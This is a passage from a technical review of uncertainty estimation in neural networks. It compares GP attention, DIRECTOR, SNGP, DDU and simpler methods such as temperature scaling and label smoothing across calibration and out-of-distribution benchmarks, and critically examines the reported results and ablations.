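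In this form, the learned values of S determine an attention layer's uncertainty. The kernel compares an input's tokens with each other, not with the training data, and those tokens can closely resemble each other even when the sentence is unlike anything in the training set. Adding reference points that stay the same for all inputs, like the inducing points in DUE, would let the variance reflect an input's distance from those points. The similarity between GP attention and SNGP is therefore partly superficial, since both use a GP but only SNGP's output layer directly compares an input with the training data.

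Requiring a symmetric kernel also restricts attention. In an ordinary transformer, an adjective can attend strongly to a noun that barely attends back. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Huu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction by using the covariance between two correlated GPs, which need not be symmetric. For example, let f have a radial basis function kernel with a length scale of 1, and let g(x) = f(x + 1). The covariance between f(1) and g(0) is 1, because g(0) is f(1). The covariance between f(0) and g(1) is exp(−2), or about 0.14, because g(1) is f(2).

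Bui and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier GP-based transformers on a variety of tasks, and they add an approximation that reduces its computation. Another successor, KEP-SVGP (2024), keeps the asymmetric matrix K_qk but builds its two GPs from K_qk K_qkᵀ and K_qkᵀ K_qk, which are always symmetric.

### The diffusion-inspired method

GP attention has a further difficulty. Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation sit between the attention layers and have no variance of their own. Dao and colleagues argue that this interrupts the flow of uncertainty through the network, and that treating each attention layer separately loses correlations between blocks. Their method, DIRECTOR, replaces the stack of blocks in a trained transformer as follows:

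1. Regroup the layers so that each block ends with attention. This doesn't change what the network computes, but each block's output now has a mean and a variance.
2. Freeze the original network and record the features before and after each block.
3. Train one new transformer block to predict the mean and spread of every step, given the current features and the number of the step. The loss also includes the NLL of the final prediction.
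4. To classify an input, apply the new block repeatedly, adding random noise at each step, and pass the result to the classifier.

The design resembles a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by applying the same network many times, removing a little noise each time. It is an alternative to distance-aware methods rather than a variant of them, because it doesn't measure distance to the training data or limit a Lipschitz constant.

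Most of the experiments use small transformers. The one for CIFAR-10 has seven layers and 6.2 million parameters. Dao and colleagues call it pretrained, but this means only that they first trained it on CIFAR-10 itself. The AUROC is for detecting house numbers:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.8% | 0.125 | 1.091 | 0.280 | 0.871 |
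| Temperature scaling | 83.8% | 0.092 | 0.658 | 0.255 | – |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | 83.8% | 0.082 | 0.609 | 0.250 | 0.895 |
| GP output layer (SV-DKL) | 83.2% | 0.116 | 0.985 | 0.280 | 0.866 |
| SGPA | 75.6% | 0.019 | 0.711 | 0.340 | 0.616 |
| KEP-SVGP in all seven layers | 82.7% | 0.070 | 0.589 | 0.259 | 0.772 |
| DIRECTOR, built on that KEP-SVGP model | 84.7% | 0.052 | 0.484 | 0.225 | 0.793 |

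SGPA had by far the lowest ECE, meaning its confidence was closest to its accuracy on familiar images. But it also had the lowest accuracy and the worst Brier score, and it was the worst at detecting unfamiliar (OOD) images. Dao and colleagues caution against judging SGPA by its ECE alone.

DIRECTOR had the best NLL and Brier score, but the ordinary transformer was better at recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar. That comparison is unreliable because DIRECTOR's AUROC varied by 0.21 and the ordinary transformer's by 0.085. The differences were more stable with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, where DIRECTOR reached an AUROC of 0.791 and the ordinary transformer 0.763.

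The baselines do not include SNGP. The closest is the last-layer Laplace approximation, which computes a variance in a similar way but without random features or spectral normalisation. It lowered NLL by 44% without reducing accuracy. SV-DKL, which learns a GP on top of the features, helped much less, so a GP output layer is not enough to ensure good calibration. In a similar test in the LRFormer paper, SNGP's own output layer lowered the NLL of a six-layer transformer on CIFAR-10 by 29% at almost the same accuracy.

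Temperature scaling did surprisingly badly, leaving an ECE of 0.092. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the experiments of Wei and colleagues had an ECE of 0.0066 after the same treatment. Dao and colleagues fit the temperature by minimising NLL on validation images, which should have removed most of any general overconfidence. The large remaining error suggests that the fit didn't work properly or that the validation images were not representative. DIRECTOR's real advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. Temperature scaling also left a high ECE, 0.057, when Dao and colleagues applied it to a version of DIRECTOR built on the ordinary transformer.

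On other tasks, DIRECTOR was sometimes less well calibrated than other methods. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.214, compared with 0.171 for temperature scaling and 0.103 for SGPA, although its accuracy was eight points higher than theirs. On IMDB, where a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, DIRECTOR had an ECE of 0.032 and temperature scaling 0.029. DIRECTOR was much better calibrated on CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Its ECE was 0.129, compared with 0.232 for temperature scaling and 0.262 for SGPA.

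At least one baseline figure must be wrong. On IMDB, the last-layer Laplace approximation has an NLL of 0.693 with no variation between runs. This is log 2, the loss of a model that always gives both classes a probability of 0.5. At the reported accuracy of 85.6%, such a model would have a Brier score of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.356, but the paper reports 0.219 and 0.058. In the OOD results, all six figures for Monte Carlo dropout are identical to those for the ordinary transformer, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

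Part of DIRECTOR's gain may come from its second round of training. Dao and colleagues also trained the same small network by *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The distilled network reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.8% for the network it imitated. DIRECTOR, built on the same ordinary transformer, reached 85.7%.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ordinary transformers had better accuracy (87.2%), ECE (0.027) and Brier score (0.190) than the single DIRECTOR model in the table. Only its NLL was slightly worse, at 0.514. An ensemble of DIRECTOR models had even better accuracy (89.7%) and ECE (0.016), so DIRECTOR and ensembling can complement each other.

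### Larger models

Dao and colleagues also tested two larger models that had been pretrained on other data. One was ViT-B/16, an 86-million-parameter image transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. DIRECTOR lowered its ECE from 0.180 to 0.016 and its NLL from 0.256 to 0.112, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.2%.

This large improvement in calibration must come from correcting underconfidence. A model that is right 97.9% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, so an ECE of 0.180 means the original model was severely underconfident, with an average confidence of about 80%. Its NLL is consistent with this, since −log 0.8 is 0.22. A temperature below 1 might have corrected most of the problem without reducing accuracy, but the comparison doesn't include one. SNGP's variance could not have helped, because it only lowers confidence.

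The other model is Qwen-2.5, a language model with 494 million parameters. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned it on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and replaced only its last three blocks because replacing all of them would have taken too much compute. The ECE fell from 0.059 to 0.055, the NLL fell from 0.330 to 0.295, and accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.1%. On the 872 sentences of the dataset's standard validation set, that rise is one more correct answer, 812 instead of 811. With so few sentences and no reported variation between runs, the change in ECE could easily be chance. ECE was about 84% of the error rate before the change and about 80% after, so the model remained almost certain of nearly every answer.

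### From classification to free text

The Qwen experiment uses a language model as a classifier with two possible answers, so it provides little evidence about the same model when it writes text. The model is also small by present standards, at 494 million parameters. The BERT model used on CLINC is even smaller and does not generate text.

A classifier makes one prediction from one complete input, so the distance between that input and the training inputs is at least well defined. A text generator makes a new prediction for every token, and its input each time is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. One could measure the distance from the training data to the prompt, to the features at each token, or to the finished answer, and one of these distances can be small while another is large. An ordinary prompt may lead to an unusual answer, and after a few odd tokens the model's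 own text may be the unfamiliar part of the input.

None of these distances directly measures whether an answer is true. Asking when an obscure author was born has the same form as thousands of questions in the training data, but the date itself may not be there. A request to copy a random string of letters is unlike any training text, yet easy to do. A distance-aware model would tend to be more confident about the date than about the string. To correct this, it would need features that place unknown authors far from known ones, and preserving the distance between sentences does not provide them.

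It is also unclear which probability should be calibrated. Suppose a model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" a probability of 0.4. Their shared meaning has a probability of 0.9, but neither wording has more than 0.5. Even correct next-token probabilities only describe which words tend to come next in the training text. If 80% of texts on a subject repeat a myth, a probability of 0.8 for the myth matches the data, although the myth is false. A distance-aware output layer could lower the probabilities of unfamiliar continuations without addressing either problem.

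SNGP's algorithm also becomes awkward at this scale. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 1,024 random features, one precision matrix per class would require about 10¹¹ numbers, far more than the number of parameters in most language models. A single shared matrix would fit easily, but it understates the variance for less likely tokens, which matter when many continuations are reasonable. Computing the matrix also requires a pass through the training data. Someone fine-tuning a public model usually has only the fine-tuning data, so the variance would be high for everything else the model learned in pretraining, as if it were unfamiliar.

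## Do these methods stay calibrated when the data shift?

A classifier that is calibrated on clear photographs stays calibrated in fog only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy does. If fog lowers its accuracy from 90% to 70%, its average confidence also has to fall to about 70%. Distance-aware methods should have an advantage because foggy photographs lie further from the training data than clear ones. Fog doesn't change the correct labels, so researchers can test this by measuring calibration on foggy photographs.

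Most results so far come from the groups that developed the methods, which measured calibration mainly on inputs similar to the training data. Other groups have since compared the methods on shifted data, but nearly all of these comparisons use convolutional networks, and some of the results reported as calibration actually measure ranking.

### Ranking mistakes on corrupted images

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels et al.) sorts deterministic uncertainty methods by how they prevent feature collapse and how they compute uncertainty. SNGP, DUE, DUQ and DDU constrain the network to preserve distances. Other methods keep the features informative without choosing a distance. For example, MIR trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the features, and DCU trains the network to tell individual images apart. SNGP, DUE and DUQ compute uncertainty from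 the model's output, while DDU, MIR, DCU and another method, PostNet, compute it from the density of the training features around the input.

Few of these methods output proper probabilities, so Postels and colleagues could not compare them by ECE. Instead, they test whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones. They call this calibration but acknowledge it is a weaker requirement than calibrated probabilities. Their first measure is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. As with OOD detection, a method can get a perfect AUROC without correct probabilities.

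Their second measure, rAULC, accepts predictions one by one, starting with the most certain, and tracks the accuracy so far. It divides each accuracy by the overall accuracy, averages the results and subtracts 1. It then divides by the value that a perfect order would give. Suppose four predictions, from most to least certain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The accuracies are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. Dividing by the overall accuracy of 0.5, averaging and subtracting 1 gives 0.33. A perfect order, with both right answers first, would give 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.57. The AUROC for the same predictions is 0.75. A random order has an rAULC of 0 on average, and the rAULC is negative when right answers tend to be ranked as less certain than wrong ones.

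Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, which are convolutional, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five strengths:

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 rAULC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (softmax entropy) | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
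| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat the plain network on all four measures. Its AUROC gain over the plain network was about three quarters of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10, and about two fifths on CIFAR-100. DUQ has no CIFAR-100 results because its training did not converge.

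DDU classified clean images as accurately as the plain network, so the problem was its uncertainty score. The test pools corruptions of all strengths, and stronger corruption causes more mistakes, so a score that measured only corruption strength would do better than chance. DDU's feature density did only moderately better than chance. Postels and colleagues explain that features also contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. They advise against relying purely on distances or densities in feature space when calibration matters, even though these methods were competitive at OOD detection.

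This test used only DDU's density score, so the result does not show that DDU's probabilities are bad. A later benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) ranked DDU's mistakes by softmax entropy instead, and DDU did slightly better than a plain network.

### Street scenes and simulated weather

Postels and colleagues also tested *semantic segmentation*, in which the network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. They again used a convolutional residual network. For SNGP, they applied the same Gaussian process (GP) layer to the features at every position in the image.

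One test added the same kinds of corruption to street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. The other used CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks were trained on midday scenes and tested on scenes in which the sun gradually moved from overhead to just below the horizon or the rain increased in four steps.

| Method | Cityscapes AUROC | Cityscapes rAULC | CARLA AUROC | CARLA rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
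| Plain network | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On the CARLA scenes, SNGP scored slightly lower than the plain network on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the plain network. The differences are tiny, so it is fairer to say that SNGP made no difference there. Dropout was clearly worse than the plain network, and the ensemble was better on one measure and worse on the other. So the advantage that all three methods had on artificially corrupted images mostly disappeared under gradual changes in light and weather. DDU's AUROC was below 0.5, which means its score tended to be higher for correctly classified pixels than for misclassified ones.

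### Does a stronger constraint help?

Postels and colleagues tested whether a stronger distance constraint improves uncertainty estimates. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with different constraint strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between constraint strength and rAULC, a measure of uncertainty quality, was 0.76 for MIR, 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. They conclude that the strength of distance-based constraints does not reliably predict the quality of the uncertainty, and suspect that the cause is the use of Euclidean distance between images.

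This is weaker evidence against distance preservation than it seems. The networks had three ordinary hidden layers and, as described, no skip connections. Without skip connections, spectral normalisation provides no lower bound on feature distances, so SNGP and DDU did not have distance-preserving features. The sign of their correlations is also unclear, because the paper does not make clear whether it correlated the rAULC with the bound or with the strength of the constraint, which increases as the bound gets smaller.

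The rotated digits cause a further problem because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The network will probably misclassify it, but the image closely resembles the 9s in the training data, so methods that measure distance from that data are unlikely to flag it as uncertain.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and measured ECE as well as ranking. They started every method from the same kind of pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, so these results also come from convolutional networks. They tested the GP layer both with spectral normalisation, as in SNGP, and without it.

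On ordinary ImageNet images, most methods, including both versions of the GP layer, came within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC for detecting mistakes. The exceptions were Mahalanobis scoring, which could not separate right answers from wrong ones, and two *evidential* methods, which output a distribution over class probabilities. The evidential methods ranked mistakes better than the plain network but were less accurate.

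Temperature scaling and the last-layer Laplace approximation were no better than the plain network at ranking mistakes, but they had much lower ECE. Both fit their confidence to labelled data held back from training. This targets calibration more directly than distance awareness does, because it compares the model's confidence with actual results.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh then corrupted the ImageNet images. At the strongest setting, the accuracy of a typical model fell from about 78% to below 25%, but its AUROC for detecting mistakes hardly changed. Mahalanobis scoring was the only exception, and AUROC was stable even for methods without a distance constraint. ECE was also fairly robust on ImageNet, but the comparison covers only the mildest corruption. On CIFAR-10, even the mildest corruption made the plain network's calibration much worse.

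They suggest that models trained on ImageNet are more robust because the dataset is varied. If so, more varied training data can provide some of the benefit expected from distance awareness, and adding distance awareness to a large pretrained model would help less.

Which method looks best also depends on the dataset. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of at most 0.5. Much of the evidence for SNGP, DUQ and LRFormer comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so those results may not hold on larger datasets.

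### The GP layer in newer comparisons

The 2025 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, which proposed replacing the softmax, compares SNGP with the Laplace approximation on several networks. This table gives the NLL on ordinary test images, with a softmax and with the normal distribution function Φ in its place:

| Network and dataset | Method | Softmax | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.972 | 0.900 |
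| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.922 | 0.888 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | GP layer | 0.867 | 0.770 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | Laplace | 0.820 | 0.796 |

The Laplace approximation did better on both networks with a softmax, but the GP layer did better on the transformer with Φ. For the GP layer, changing the output function mattered more than choosing between the two methods. The transformer result may also involve no distance constraint, since the paper labels it "GP" instead of "SNGP", and the 2024 benchmark uses "GP" for the version without spectral normalisation.

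On ImageNet, the study reports an NLL of 0.937 for a plain ResNet-50 with a softmax and 0.866 for a version of SNGP on the same architecture, which had an ECE of 0.058. However, this version used an output formula in which SNGP's variance cancels out, so the improvement cannot come from lowering confidence on distant inputs. The study did not compare SNGP with deep ensembles, and it used corrupted images to test OOD detection, not calibration.

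Hofman and colleagues compare SNGP with both a plain network and a ten-member ensemble. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and trained a smaller residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. In their *selective prediction* test, the model refuses to answer for a growing share of its most uncertain inputs, and the score is its average accuracy on the rest. They also measure the AUROC for detecting "near" OOD images, which resemble the training classes, and "far" ones, which do not:

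| Method | ImageNet selective | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 selective | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
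| Label smoothing | 0.905 | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.979 | 0.767 | 0.830 |

SNGP scored below the plain network, the ensemble and temperature scaling in all six columns. Results on CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to results on ImageNet. DDU, for example, detected near-OOD images about as well as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but far worse than the plain network on ImageNet.

The OOD results may understate what SNGP can do. Hofman and colleagues draw 100 random sets of logits from the GP and measure how much the predictions disagree. In the 2024 benchmark, such disagreement was often not the best score for detecting OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues got some of their best results with a different score, and they tuned the layer's amplitude for each dataset. But SNGP also did worse than the plain network at selective prediction, which doesn't use the disagreement score. Its low selective prediction score on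 ImageNet may partly reflect lower accuracy, since the measure increases with both accuracy and ranking quality.

Temperature scaling changed the OOD results even though it uses the same temperature for every input. With more than two classes, dividing all logits by the same number can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose an ImageNet model's top two logits for one image differ by 1, and the other 998 are low enough to ignore. For a second image, the top logit is 8 and the other 999 are 0. The model's confidence is 0.73 for the first image and 0.75 for the second. With a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.05, so the second image is now the more uncertain one.

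### Does SNGP match deep ensembles?

A July 2026 survey describes SNGP as matching deep ensembles. The inventors' experiment supports this for one transformer, BERT, with which SNGP and an ensemble of ten networks had similar ECE and OOD detection. In the independent comparisons, which all used convolutional networks, SNGP roughly matched the ensemble at ranking mistakes in street scenes, but did worse on corrupted CIFAR images and on every measure that Hofman and colleagues report.

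These benchmark numbers measure ranking, so SNGP's probabilities could still be as well calibrated as an ensemble's. But the numbers contradict the survey's statement as a general claim about the quality of SNGP's uncertainty. In the *probly* benchmark, SNGP did worse than the ensemble of ten trained networks and even the single plain network.

### A favourable case from pathology

SNGP did much better in Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*. They trained ResNet-18 networks, again convolutional, to classify white blood cells or amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain). They then measured the AUROC for detecting images from other datasets:

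| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells from another dataset | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Colon tissue (larger dataset) | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Amyloid plaques | Plaques from another dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Amyloid plaques | Colon tissue (larger dataset) | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
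| Amyloid plaques | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

The gains are large, and SNGP took only about 10% longer per image than the plain network. But they are large partly because the baseline was weak. The plain network trained on blood cells was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells. Meleti and Nirschl did not test an ensemble, temperature scaling or a Mahalanobis score, so a simpler method might also have fixed this. Most of their unfamiliar images also show a completely different tissue. This is a useful test for catching misfiled slides, but a different tissue is much easier to detect than a subtle change in how another laboratory prepares the same tissue.

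The paper reports ECE only on familiar images, where it was already very low and fell from 0.004 to 0.003 for blood cells and from 0.006 to 0.005 for plaques. The second plaque dataset has the same classes as the first, so it could have been used to measure calibration under a real shift. SNGP's AUROC of 0.448 on these images may not be a failure, because the model should be as confident about them as about the familiar plaques if it classifies both equally accurately. If its accuracy drops on the second dataset, it is overconfident. Its accuracy and ECE there would show which is the case, but the paper reports neither.

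### Simpler methods under natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration under realistic shifts for models including convolutional networks and transformers. The test images come from different scanners, hospitals or places than the training images, or are drawings instead of photographs. The study did not include SNGP, but its results are a baseline that SNGP would have to beat.

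Among the training methods, combining *label smoothing* with *entropy regularisation* gave the best calibrated probabilities before any later correction. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target probability from the true class to all classes equally. With a share of 0.05 and ten classes, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the loss that rewards less concentrated predictions. Both techniques discourage extreme confidence without measuring distance.

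These techniques are unnecessary if the developer corrects the probabilities after training. For a single model, fitting the correction on held-out data that included a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) gave the most robust calibration, whether the correction was temperature scaling or a similar method. Ensembles also improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results overall. For these, correcting each member before averaging and leaving out the unrelated images worked better.

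Improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. For example, suppose a model uses a single temperature for all images. Its confidence and accuracy are both 95% on familiar images, but on images from a new hospital, its confidence is 92% and its accuracy is only 80%. Raising the temperature enough to lower both confidences by 6 percentage points would halve the calibration error on the new images, from 12 points to 6, but create a 6-point error on the familiar ones.

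This is the best argument for adding a distance-aware layer to these simpler methods. SNGP's temperature varies between inputs, so the method could lower confidence on the new hospital's images while barely changing it on the familiar ones. That would require features that separate the two hospitals and a variance of the right size, but tuning on familiar data does not ensure that the variance is right.

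Roschewitz and colleagues tested a related method, *density-aware calibration*, which also gives each input its own temperature. The temperature depends on the input's distances to its nearest neighbours in the features of several layers, but the method is applied to an already trained network and does not constrain the features. They conclude that recent methods designed for shifted data, including this one, do not necessarily improve much on simpler corrections. This makes a large benefit from SNGP less likely, although SNGP also changes how the network learns its features.

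None of these comparisons tests whether SNGP is better calibrated under natural shift than label smoothing with entropy regularisation, or than temperature scaling with a few unrelated images. Hofman and colleagues include SNGP, label smoothing and ordinary temperature scaling, but measure only ranking. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing harmed OOD detection more than SNGP did (AUROC 0.767 against 0.847 for near OOD images), but on ImageNet it did better than SNGP. So a developer who needs both good detection and calibrated probabilities can't assume that label smoothing can replace a distance-aware layer. A fair test would train the same network with each method, apply the same correction to all of them, and report ECE and OOD detection on data from a new source.

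## Is distance preservation what produces the gains?

SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process (GP) output layer. In theory, the GP layer needs spectral normalisation to prevent feature collapse. But if the combination improves results, the gain could come from the GP layer alone or from the regularising effect of smaller weights, rather than from distance preservation.

### Two versions of the same ablation

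Liu and colleagues tested each change separately on convolutional residual networks, first in 2020 and again for the 2022 version of their paper. The table gives the ECE on ordinary test images:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2020 | CIFAR-100, 2022 | ImageNet, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.032 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.098 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
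| GP layer only | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

Spectral normalisation alone never clearly improved calibration on these images, but in the 2020 results it improved it substantially in networks with a GP layer. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation alone raised ECE by 0.013 and the GP layer alone lowered it by 0.021. If these effects were additive, SNGP, which combines the two, would have had an ECE of 0.077, but it had 0.025. The theory predicts this kind of interaction.

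In the 2022 results, the interaction almost disappears. The GP layer alone lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.034, and adding the constraint lowered it by another 0.004, which is no more than the variation between training runs. The results on corrupted CIFAR-100 images changed in the same way. In 2020, adding the constraint to a GP layer lowered the ECE from 0.166 to 0.117. In 2022, the ECE was 0.059 without the constraint and 0.060 with it.

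Distance preservation should matter most for OOD detection, but its benefit shrank there too. In the 2022 results, networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.964 with the GP layer alone and 0.960 with both the GP layer and the distance-preserving constraint. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.835 with the GP layer alone and 0.846 with both, and it varied by about 0.02 between runs. The 2020 results had favoured the constraint on both tasks, although they used a different measure and a different uncertainty score.

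The large benefit from spectral normalisation alone in one 2020 result probably reflects an anomalously low score for the plain network. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting house numbers was 0.781 without spectral normalisation and 0.974 with it. But there was almost no difference for networks trained on CIFAR-100 (0.882 without it and 0.879 with it), and AUROCs reported in 2022 for the CIFAR-10 task were 0.946 without it and 0.945 with it.

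Tuning is the most likely reason for the change between the two versions. The formulas in the 2020 paper give the GP no adjustable amplitude. Liu and colleagues tuned the amplitude in 2022, so the GP layer could reach the right overall level of confidence without the constraint. The 2022 version also computes the precision matrix as an exact sum instead of a moving average. No experiment tests these changes separately, so this explanation is a guess.

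It does affect how much we can conclude from the BERT experiment. In that experiment too, ECE fell only when both changes were combined, but those figures all date from 2020, so it is unclear whether the interaction would persist with better tuning.

In the ImageNet column, spectral normalisation alone raised the ECE on clean images from 0.032 to 0.079 but lowered it on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.074, with almost the same accuracy. This suggests that the constraint may have made the network less confident in general, which would make it too cautious on clean images and less overconfident on corrupted ones. Both changes in ECE would then be a side effect of the constraint rather than a result of preserving distances.

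Liu and colleagues also combined the GP layer with DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty. On CIFAR-100, this network had an ECE of 0.112, about the same as the plain network's and more than three times that of the GP layer alone. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.777, lower than the plain network's 0.799. So a constraint meant to preserve distances can cancel the benefit of a distance-aware output layer.

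Distance preservation may still be useful despite these results. The GP-only networks may have preserved distances well enough without a constraint. Smith and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks tended to keep coarse differences between images with or without spectral normalisation. The bound may also have been too loose to change much. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the distances.

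### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measured them and also compared each model's epistemic uncertainty with a correct value. Real data don't come with such a value, so the researchers took the inputs from 13 real data tables, such as chemical measurements of wine, and generated the numbers to be predicted themselves. For each task, they drew a random function from a known distribution, computed its value for every row and added noise of a known size. The functions came from a GP, sets of decision trees or small neural networks. Because the distribution is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible function given the training data.

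Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is the *posterior excess risk*, the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the values of the functions that remain plausible. Suppose three functions are equally plausible, with values 1, 2 and 3 at some input, and the model predicts 2.5. The squared differences are 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so the excess risk is 0.92. Of this, 0.67 is the *posterior variance*, the spread of the three values around their mean of 2. The other 0.25 is the squared distance between the model's prediction and that mean, which an uncertainty estimate misses if it captures only the spread.

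Wizgall and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between each model's estimates and the correct values. This correlation is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order. Like the AUROC, it ignores the size of the estimates, so the benchmark tests ranking and not calibration.

A regression version of SNGP was among the best of 17 methods, together with GPs applied directly to the inputs. Its uncertainty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the excess risk, compared with 0.38 for *deep kernel learning*, which puts a GP on unconstrained features. This gap may not be due to the constraint, because the two methods differ in other ways. The deep kernel network had no skip connections and compressed its features to between two and eight numbers, and its GP layer used a different kernel and no random features. The benchmark does not include SNGP without spectral normalisation, which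 would be needed to isolate the constraint's effect.

The tasks also suit distance-aware methods. When the true function comes from a GP, the correct posterior variance at an input depends directly on the kernel values between that input and the training inputs. Methods ranked somewhat better on data from sources they resembled, although GPs and SNGP ranked highest for all three sources.

### Spectral normalisation against weight decay

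In the more informative experiment, Wizgall and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to eight other methods, all built on the same small residual network with one to four blocks. As a control, they also trained each method with strong weight decay, a standard regulariser. They tuned the other settings separately for each version. If spectral normalisation helps only because it keeps weights small, weight decay should help about as much.

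To measure preservation, they drew 20,000 pairs of inputs per task, kept the closest quarter, and computed the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances. The residual-block theorem does not cover these networks because the bounds went up to 3 and each block applies a ReLU after adding the skip connection, which can map different inputs to the same features. The experiment therefore tests how well the networks preserve distances in practice, without a guarantee.

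| Method | Source of its uncertainty | Preservation, with spectral normalisation | Agreement with excess risk, with spectral normalisation | Agreement with excess risk, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | features of one network | +0.172 | +0.103 | +0.049 |
| Laplace with a GP prior (FSP) | features of one network | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.046 |
| DEUP | a second network that predicts errors | +0.345 | +0.108 | +0.020 |
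| Evidential | extra outputs of one network | +0.184 | +0.109 | +0.023 |
| SWAG | weights sampled around a training path | +0.237 | −0.080 | −0.016 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | disagreement between passes | +0.244 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Deep ensemble | disagreement between networks | +0.179 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Bagging | disagreement between networks trained on different subsets | +0.150 | −0.026 | −0.035 |

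All figures are changes from the plain network. Spectral normalisation improved distance preservation for every method, by 0.21 on average, while weight decay left it almost unchanged. But spectral normalisation improved epistemic uncertainty estimates for only the first four methods. Ensembles and dropout estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, and keeping features apart within each network does not make those predictions disagree on the inputs where uncertainty should be high. SWAG's estimates got clearly worse, even though its preservation rose more than that of the Laplace methods.

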